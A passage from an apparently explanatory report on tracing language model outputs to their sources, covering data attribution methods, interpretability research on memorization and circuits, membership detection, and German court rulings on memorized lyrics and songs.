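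The Hessian's size is the other obstacle. It has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 125 million parameters has a Hessian with about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill about 62 petabytes at four bytes each. Practical methods therefore replace the Hessian with something smaller, and they differ mainly in what they replace it with.

Gradient similarity ignores the Hessian and scores an example by the angle between its gradient and the query's. TrackStar, which Tyler Chang and colleagues published in 2025, estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves. It gives less weight to directions common among the gradients, so matches in unusual directions count more. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately with two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the error signals that training sends back through it. In theory K-FAC is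 the most faithful of these approximations, and a variant called EK-FAC corrects it further with another pass through the data. To save space, many implementations also compress each gradient into a shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves the angles between gradients.

Trajectory methods start from the training step at which the model saw an example and calculate how a small change at that step would have affected the final weights through every later update. They do not assume that training reached a minimum, but they require a record of the training run, which outsiders rarely have.

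### Surface overlap and keyword search

Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using an approximation method called EK-FAC. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team examined the highest-scoring texts and found that the scores depended mostly on surface features rather than meaning, although the matches were more abstract for larger models.

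Facts allow a clearer check of these estimates, because a reader can tell whether a text states a given fact. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The 500 highest-scoring texts included a document that supported the fact in only 30% to 55% of cases. Tyler Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 was better at finding texts that state the fact, even though it does not use the model.

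These studies examined which texts scored highly but did not establish that the model had learned the fact from those texts. A sentence about Berlin might score highly for "Paris is the capital of France" because the two sentences have the same form, or because the model learned something relevant from it. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to know where the model's ability came from.

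### A test by removal and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues designed their experiment to supply that knowledge. It tests four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, and has three steps:

1. Find the training sentences that contain the pattern or support the fact, and remove them.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
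3. Calculate influence scores for the first model's answers, and check whether the sentences from the first step rank highest.

Each question in the grammar tests is a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model answers correctly if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. For a fact, the model has to rank the right answer above all the alternatives in three wordings. The models followed the design of GPT-2, with 125 million parameters for those trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens and 356 million for those trained on more. The main corpus was a collection of public-domain and openly licensed texts. Because it supported few of the facts, the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

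Scoring every sentence would have taken too much computation, so the researchers scored a sample of 5 million. For facts, they also scored the relevant sentences. The table gives results for the 356-million-parameter models. The last column shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for whichever influence method did best.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, sentences removed | Questions kept | Share of top ten |
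|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% |
| Facts, main corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

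K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity was the weakest overall. In most combinations of pattern, method and corpus size, sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest. The scores are therefore informative, but most of the ten top-scoring sentences for a fact usually did not state it.

The removal step worked less well for facts than for grammar. The Wikipedia model was right on roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported, and the model trained without the supporting sentences missed only 261 of those. It must have answered the other 400 or so from evidence the filter left in. The filter kept sentences that mention only one of the two names if that name was very common, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have removed much of the corpus. The filter may also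 have missed some ways of writing a name.

Many of the sentences without the property were still related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee" does not contain "himself", but it could help a model learn that the word after "hurt" should agree with "boy". For facts, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments' high ranking to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

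Keyword search with BM25 found sentences with "himself" and similar words perfectly and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but did worse on everything else, including facts. The scoring put BM25 at a disadvantage, because the researchers ranked each sentence by its score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. If the answers are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction cancels the word "Paris", so BM25 can no longer favour sentences that contain both "Paris" and "France". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the right answer alone, so its weaker results do not overturn Tyler Chang and colleagues' finding.

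The subtraction also matters in practice, because an engineer tracing a real output has no matching wrong version to subtract. The influence methods did about as well without the subtraction for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but they needed it for "himself" and "anymore". The researchers also trained each model with only one random seed, and all their models were tiny by current standards.

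### Influence without stating the fact

If a model can learn a fact from related sentences that don't state it, the comparison with keyword search may use the wrong standard. BM25 can also find texts that state the fact but had no effect on the model. The fair test would then be to remove the high-scoring texts, retrain, and see whether the model gets worse.

Dai and colleagues ran that test for grammar. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia and scored every training sentence for its influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they discarded the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the models. Accuracy on new examples fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, and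 there was a drop for all 15 patterns in all five models.

Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, in the five cases where the corpus had that many, though many other sentences with the pattern often remained. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. So for grammar, the reply is right, and keyword search misses much of what the model learned from.

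In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned a function's value only from the documents about that function, so an attribution method that ranks documents about other functions higher has probably made a mistake.

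With one document per fact, TRAK, a method that uses compressed gradients, found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 still did well because a function's name is a rare word that appears in every document about that function.

Yu and colleagues found two causes. One is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, so the few that state the fact get lost among the rest. The other is in the loss itself. For a token that the model predicts with probability p,

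gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −ln[p/(1 − p)]. If p is 99%, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the other. The tokens that a model has learned best therefore contribute least to the score. Memorized text consists largely of such tokens, so the standard scores may be weakest for copied passages, although the experiment did not test any.

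Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the simplest method's recall from 1% to 100% in one test. The new loss also helped on an existing dataset of real-world facts. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy dropped by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the new loss. The original scores had therefore missed documents that mattered, even when importance is measured by retraining.

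Ordinary generated text is harder to test, because no passage in the corpus is the right answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) uses a check that takes less compute than retraining. It gives a GPT-2-style model one extra training step on the texts that a method ranked highest, then measures how much the output's probability changes, up or down. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the top-ranked text from BM25, a keyword search method, changed the probability by an average of 159%, compared with 3.9% for the top-ranked text from TrackStar, an influence method, and 1.6% for a random text. Keyword search was better at finding influential text in this test, which weakens the argument that it only looks better than influence methods because the standard is unfair.

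The researchers' own method trains the finished model briefly towards the output, and separately away from it, then finds the training texts whose loss differs most between the two resulting models. For a model trained on literary texts, the method's top 20 texts changed the output's probability by 471%, compared with 104% for the top 20 chosen by BM25. When the researchers removed the top texts and retrained from scratch, their method's choices again had the largest effect, but they tested only four outputs this way.

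### Different methods and different runs

Two methods may give unrelated lists of training examples for the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models and five fine-tuning datasets. The methods fell into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activity, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. One test measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method will rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between the shared-word and embedding families.

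When two methods disagree, the choice of method can decide the result, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. Two methods that agree could still share an error, so agreement would not prove them right.

Trajectory methods should be more faithful because they follow the actual training process, but many wrongly assume plain gradient descent. Developers almost always use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to earlier gradients. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared the scores from both versions with the results of a restricted kind of retraining. They left an example out of one training step, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the scores ranked the examples by their actual effects.

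For GPT-2, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate tested and from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest rate and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Both models had already finished their main training, so these tests covered only the later updates.

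*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. It then tried to trace influence through the entire run using MAGIC, a trajectory method that works through the actual training updates. In an 86-million-parameter model, the quantity MAGIC tracks grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth made every score finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, close to chance.

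The same method worked well over short stretches of training. In a 152-million-parameter model, its scores for windows of 100 training steps correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the results of removing text and retraining from the start of the window.

The accurate scores applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. A block that helped in one run was no more likely than chance to help in another. A text can therefore cause an output in one trained model but not in another with the same design and data.

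Broader patterns did repeat. In every run, two of the four kinds of arithmetic text (worked examples, and simple sums and products) were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

### When thousands of examples each contribute slightly

Texts that each have a small effect on an output can have a large effect together, and adding up their individual scores can underestimate it. In the model with 50 "midnight" passages, removing any one of them lowers the probability of "midnight" only from 5% to 4.9%. The 50 scores add up to 50 × 0.019 = 0.95, which predicts that removing all the passages would lower the probability to 1.9%. It would actually fall to zero.

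Duplicates also make the leave-one-out effect misleading. If two pages state a fact and either is enough to teach it, removing one changes nothing, so both pages get an influence of zero. Similarly, the two networks trained on separate photographs produced nearly identical faces, so even replacing all the photographs barely changed the output.

One response is to average an example's effect over every possible selection of the other examples. Each of the two pages then gets half the credit, because it affects the output only when the other is absent. Calculating this average exactly is infeasible, since even 300 documents have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible selections. The method would also spread the credit for a common phrase over so many pages that each share would be close to zero.

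Another response is to measure the effect of groups of training examples. Lee and colleagues removed one kind of arithmetic text at a time from part of the 152-million-parameter model's training and tested it on 200 held-out problems. Without worked examples, the model solved none of them, compared with an average of 148 after the same amount of random text was removed. It solved 126 without simple sums and products, 139 without arithmetic written as code, and about 144 without arithmetic described in ordinary sentences. These results are easier to interpret than a ranking of single blocks. However, the worked examples had the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have failed because it lost the layout rather than the arithmetic.

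The answer also depends on how someone groups the training examples. Removing a novelist's books might barely change the model's style if the corpus also holds reviews, summaries and imitations of them. Removing all of that material together might change the style considerably, but attributing the whole change to the novelist would credit them with other people's writing. Retraining can measure the effect of any group, but it cannot determine which grouping is fair. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attribution could lead to unfair payments to rights holders or unwarranted blame.

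For a sentence built from common patterns, the most accurate answer may be a description of the kinds of text that made it likely, with a measured effect for each kind. A list of the top ten documents can look more precise than the scores justify, because the first document may have contributed barely more than the ten-thousandth. Readers also need to see how quickly the scores fall and how much the output's probability changes when all ten documents are removed from the training data.

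## What interpretability shows about recall and generation

Data attribution searches the training data for the source of an output. Interpretability research examines the computation that produced the output, and in principle it could show whether a model recited a passage or composed it. Researchers can now trace parts of this computation in commercial models, and can stop an open model from reciting most of the text it has memorized. It is much harder to tell from a language model's internal activity whether a particular output is a copy.

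### Probes and sparse features

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. To find out whether a model distinguishes French from English, a researcher records activations for texts in both languages, trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest. If the probe identifies the language of the test texts accurately, the activations contain information about which language a text is in.

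The model may still make no use of it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measure the difference. (They are not the team that traced grammatical patterns to training sentences.) They train a probe to predict the next token from one layer's activations. They also feed the same activations straight into the model's own final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, and compare the two losses:

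readout gap = loss from the model's final step − loss from the probe

In early layers, the probe could recover some information about the next token, while the model's final step, applied to the same activations, did worse than a baseline that ignored the text. The gap between the two narrowed in later layers. Part of the gap arises because early activations are not yet in the form the final step requires, but it also shows how much information a probe can find that the model is not yet using.

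A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Single computing units (neurons) are a poor guide to what else is there, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once. Training minimizes

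(rebuilding error)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a label, such as "Texas". The rebuilding is never perfect, so some activity remains without a label. And a feature that helps to rebuild the activations may not correspond to anything that causes the output.

### Tracing a circuit

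Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, link features into circuits. Their method, developed at Anthropic, treats the two main parts of a language model differently. Attention layers move information between tokens, and perceptron layers process the information at each token. The method has six steps:

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the perceptron layers with a small number of active features.
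2. They put these features in place of the perceptron layers, which gives them a simplified replacement model.
3. For one chosen prompt, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the replacement goes wrong.
4. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output.
5. They discard the features and links that matter least and draw a diagram of the rest.
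6. They suppress or add features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

Each simplification leaves something unexplained. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder (10 million features) had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts when run without corrections. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded trivial cases. With the corrections, which nobody can interpret, the outputs match exactly. Because the method copies the attention patterns, the diagram shows what information moved between words but not why. Step 5 typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the diagram explains, and the remaining diagram can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands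 of links.

The method can nevertheless show a model building something new. Ameisen and colleagues invented an organization and gave the test model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The diagram has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a feature for its first letter, and from there to the output. "National" had little influence, but the researchers suspect it acted through the attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

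In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They roughly estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations have since replicated and extended the work, which they describe on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

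### Recall and composition in one answer

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, which is consistent with the model combining the two facts.

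The diagram also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", which look like a memorized shortcut. Both routes contribute to the same word, and the longer one itself consists of two recalled facts, so it would be wrong to classify this answer as only recall or only reasoning.

A 2026 result is a reason for caution about such diagrams. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, tested the method on a small logical network whose true computation was known. The transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but hid how the network had reached them. The usual penalty for active features can encourage this, because a feature that writes to all later layers can skip the intermediate stages. There is also preliminary evidence from real language models, where transcoders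 that work one layer at a time sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

An error of this kind would make reasoning look like recall. It is less of a concern for the "Texas" step, because swapping that step out in the original model changed the answer as predicted. The evidence for the shortcut depends more on the diagram.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a model wrote a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined.

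This is good evidence that the model wrote the line to reach a rhyme, but not that the line is new, because the circuit would be the same if the line already appeared in a book outside the training corpus.

### Where memorized text sits in the weights

Circuit tracing examines one prompt at a time. Other researchers have asked whether memorized text is stored in particular weights, which a developer could then delete, and their answers conflict. Some identified internal activity involved in reciting passages and could steer it while the model was running. Other early studies found memorization hard to pinpoint, and Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) agree with them in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They think memorization is probably spread over many weights, although they could link recitation to certain directions in some layers.

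The studies partly disagree because some look for weights that can be switched off to stop a model from reciting a given list of passages, while others look for weights on which all recitation depends. BalancedSubnet, a method that Merullo and colleagues used for comparison, takes the first approach. It learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model does badly on a list of memorized passages but well on other text. In OLMo-2 7B, this reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 6% on passages that came from the same corpus but weren't on the list. But the edited model still recited 60% of a separate set of historical quotations. A researcher who tested only the passages from the corpus might conclude that the method had located the model's memorized text.

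Switching off a weight can also stop a recitation without removing the stored wording. If the weight helps the model recognize the opening words, the rest of the passage may depend on other weights. Some passages may not be stored in a single place. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a memorized passage from several similar texts in its training data.

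### Editing out recitation

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for weights that matter to recitation in general. They used the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian describes in influence functions. Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorized passage curves sharply in some directions, so a small change to the weights in those directions can destroy the memory.

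Averaging over many passages reverses the pattern. If each of 1,000 memorized passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others, the average curvature in each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that all the passages share, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1. General abilities should therefore depend on directions with high average curvature, and memorized passages on flatter ones.

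The edit removes the flatter directions from selected weight matrices (the tables of weights that connect one set of signals to the next):

1. The researchers run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each matrix, they record the signals that enter it and the error signals that training would send back.
2. They find the main directions of the incoming signals, vⱼ, with average squared strengths μⱼ, and those of the error signals, uᵢ, with average squared strengths λᵢ.
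3. They write the matrix W as a sum of components, each of which connects one incoming direction to one outgoing direction.
4. They rank the components by estimated curvature, keep the highest until these hold 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps use

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with the curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢμⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the amount of each component in the matrix. If the λ values are 8 and 2 and the μ values are 6 and 4, the four curvatures are 48, 32, 12 and 8. The first falls short of 60% of the total of 100, so the edit keeps the first two and deletes the others.

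Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They tested the edited model on passages from the training corpus, giving it 64 tokens and checking the next 48, and on historical quotations, checking the last eight tokens. They had chosen text that the unedited model recited, so the table shows how much of that recitation survived the edit.

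| Version of the model | Corpus passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Edit by component size | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The curvature edit made the model noticeably worse at predicting text, raising its loss by about 0.26 bits per token. The edit did not require a list of passages to forget, though the researchers used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

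The edit in the third row weakens the case for curvature. It ranks components by their size in the matrix, without using any data, and did about as well as the curvature edit. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived, compared with 39.6% for the edit by size.

The model could also still produce some memorized text. Recitation rates after the curvature edit rise to 8.8% of passages and 23.8% of quotations if outputs at least 75% similar to the original are counted. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have erased the text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

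The edit worked especially well on an image classifier. In its training data, 10% of the images had random labels, and it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, the share of these images that it gave the random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share that it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The classifier had evidently learned enough to recognize most of these images, but the memorized labels had overridden that knowledge.

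### Which abilities suffer

The edited language model also got worse at tasks that most people would not call copying. The next table shows how much of the unedited model's accuracy it kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
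| Recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most for rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries. This fits Feldman's argument that models have to memorize rare examples, although the researchers ranked the facts only roughly by how common they are.

The damage to arithmetic was surprisingly specific. On a problem asking for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model produced the same working as the original, including the final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the deleted components held memorized sums or were precise mechanisms for calculation that few other tasks use.

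Preventing copying this way would therefore also remove some of the model's factual knowledge and weaken its arithmetic. A correct sum can be new to the model even if it depends on narrowly used weights, so damage from the edit doesn't prove that an output was memorized.

### Whether activity gives recitation away

The flat directions might help detect recitation while the model is running. At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

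These are averages, and simple arithmetic produced a pattern much like that of memorized passages, so a detector that relied on the pattern might flag a correct sum as recitation. Merullo and colleagues did not test how well the difference identifies individual outputs. For Stable Diffusion, by contrast, detectors that use internal signals separate known copies from ordinary pictures almost perfectly. That accuracy may not carry over to text, where many outputs fall between a recited paragraph and a new sentence.

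In October 2026, Dai and colleagues tested whether a model's activations show that a text was in its training set. They trained probes to separate texts the model had trained on (members) from texts it had not, and measured the probes' performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

For the open-weight model Qwen2-7B, the best layer reached 0.78. However, the members were older than the non-members, so the probe could have succeeded by recognizing newer topics or wording. The signal passed two controls. A classifier that saw only the words and simple statistics of each text did substantially worse than the probe, and a probe trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. But the first control doesn't rule out the age difference as an explanation, because a large language model represents far more about a text than word counts do, including clues to its date that the probe could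 use.

The signal was much weaker when the groups were not defined by date. For Tulu 3, an open model with published post-training data, the researchers compared texts from that data with similar texts held out of it. The best AUC was 0.605 for a set of chatbot conversations and 0.553 for a multilingual set of instructions.

The cleanest comparison used mathematics problems that the researchers randomly assigned to two groups before training a model on one of them. The AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across the layers, about the same as the 0.29 to 0.55 measured before training. The model's ordinary loss on each text separated the groups better, with an AUC of 0.61. The test used only 64 problems at a time, so it could have missed a weak signal. Still, the strongest result came from the comparison with the most obvious alternative explanation for its result, and there was no sign of the signal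 when problems were assigned at random.

The kind of training also affects whether a model's loss can identify its training data. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on 64 mathematics problems, using two methods, and compared those problems with 64 others. With ordinary training on the written solutions, the loss separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.661 after one pass and 0.908 after two. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers and never showed the model the written solutions, the AUC was 0.494, about chance. Even so, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The size of this difference is uncertain, but it suggests that training on a problem can change a model's answers even when the loss does not distinguish that problem from others.

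Finding no signal is weak evidence that a company did not train on a text. Even a strong signal that it did would not show that the model drew on the text for the output in question.

### Asking the model

When asked where an output came from, a model generates more text, which does not necessarily describe the computation behind the original output. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example in simple addition.

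Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced how it produced its answer, 95. One path estimated the sum as "near 92". Another handled the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to "ends in 5". Together, the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools but not the one the circuit used.

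Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns the two tasks. It learns to add through whatever weight adjustments reduce the loss, while it learns to explain addition from explanations that people wrote. This training doesn't require the explanation to match the circuit the model uses to add.

The same reasoning applies to a question like "Did you copy this paragraph?" A model has learned from many texts how people answer questions about sources, but it has no record of which page changed which weight. It may still identify a famous passage correctly because many pages in the corpus name the author, but such pages may not exist for an obscure passage. A wrong source can also sound convincing. In another case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model wrongly attributed a paper to a researcher. Its activity suggested that familiarity with the name had suppressed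 the usual "can't answer" response, even though the model lacked information about the researcher's papers.

The addition circuit also shows that a model can use a memorized step to produce a new answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "6 + 9" feature as part of a memorized addition table. It was active in astronomical tables and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998.

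### From circuits to training examples

A circuit shows how a network computed an output, but not which training examples led it to compute that way. The model may have learned to add 6 and 9 from school exercises, price lists, railway timetables and thousands of citations, and many different selections of those texts could have produced the same feature. The two networks that drew nearly the same face were trained on separate photographs, so even if their circuits were identical, the circuits would not show which photographs each network had learned from.

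Mechanistic data attribution tries to join the two kinds of evidence by tracing an internal component, rather than an output, back to training examples. One way is to adapt the influence function. If a is the activity of a feature on some prompt, the influence of training example z on that feature is

−∇aᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where a positive value means that the example made the feature more active. The result would be more specific than a score for the whole output. A researcher could ask separately which texts strengthened "Dallas is in Texas" and which strengthened "the capital of Texas is Austin".

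The method would have the same problems as influence functions, including scores that change from one training run to another. A researcher who removes the high-scoring texts and retrains the model would also have to find the same feature in the new network, where it may have split in two or merged with another. If the feature seems to be missing, removing the texts may have prevented it from forming, or the search tool may have failed to find it.

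Another approach is to build the model so that its parts have known meanings from the start. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model that trained on text labelled with about 33,000 concepts. Before it chooses a token, the model splits its activations into three parts, and the score of each candidate token is an exact sum:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

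The sum gives how much each concept contributed at the last step. It does not explain why a concept was active, because the network that determines which concepts are active is still an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models.

Madsen and colleagues also say the model can trace an output to its training data, but by a different method. The system condenses a chunk of the output into a list of numbers, translates the list into the format of a separate embedding model, and retrieves the most similar of about 11 billion training chunks. They call this similarity retrieval and "a scalable proxy for influence" rather than a causal account. In a test that used chunks from the search index as queries, the right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that the retrieved texts influenced an output.

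Such a search could still help find the source of a paraphrase. But it returns the nearest chunks whether or not the model learned anything from them, and the model may have learned the skill it used from a text on a different subject.

### Will the gap close?

Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic that a model's computation can be explained. They report that a trained researcher can often see the main mechanism in a successful diagram within ten minutes and the overall picture within two hours, and they expect better methods to replace the present one. In his essay, Amodei also treats the opacity of models as a problem that research can solve. Madsen and colleagues think developers should build interpretability into training instead of trying to explain finished models. In their experiments, the penalty for doing so did not grow with scale, and Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average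 benchmark results of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

There are good reasons to doubt how much interpretability can show. Gan and colleagues write that researchers still have to treat language models largely as black boxes, because of their size and because large models behave in ways that small ones do not. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the complexity of the model's computation, even for simple prompts. They warn that an audit with their method could easily miss the computation that matters. According to the 2026 work on unfaithful circuits, a diagram can predict a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them.

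Progress on circuits would probably help most with identifying recall. A reliable method could show whether a model relied on a memorized shortcut or assembled its answer from the prompt. Tracing the answer to particular training examples requires records that can't be read from the finished weights, such as the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Developers can keep these records, but even with them, researchers have so far traced influence accurately only over short stretches of training.

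## Disputed cases in court and in science

Judges and scientists sometimes have to decide where an output came from even though nobody can trace it through the model. They mostly use the kind of evidence long used in plagiarism disputes: how closely the output matches earlier work, who had access to that work, and what the user supplied. This evidence was enough for a Munich court to decide two cases about songs and for a mathematician to correct a claim about unsolved problems, but it has not settled a dispute over who discovered an enzyme system.

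### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the court found that both the models' weights and the chatbot's answers reproduced the lyrics without authorization.

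According to its press release, the court reached this conclusion by comparing lyrics from the training data with the chatbot's answers to simple prompts. It found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so it did not need to examine the model's weights. As with the *New York Times* articles that ChatGPT continued, ruling out the prompt and chance leaves the model as the source. This argument holds only if the chatbot did not look the lyrics up, so anyone who repeats such a test has to switch off web search first.

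OpenAI relied on a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The judges held that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model, and that storing the lyrics as probability values made no difference. They also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs because OpenAI designs and trains the models.

In 2026, GEMA won most of a second case in Munich, against the music generator Suno. The case concerned the music, but not the lyrics, of six well-known songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and "Rasputin". According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, GEMA gave Suno each song's original lyrics, title and musical style but specified nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court recognized original elements of the songs in the output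 and again ruled out coincidence. It concluded that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained all six songs.

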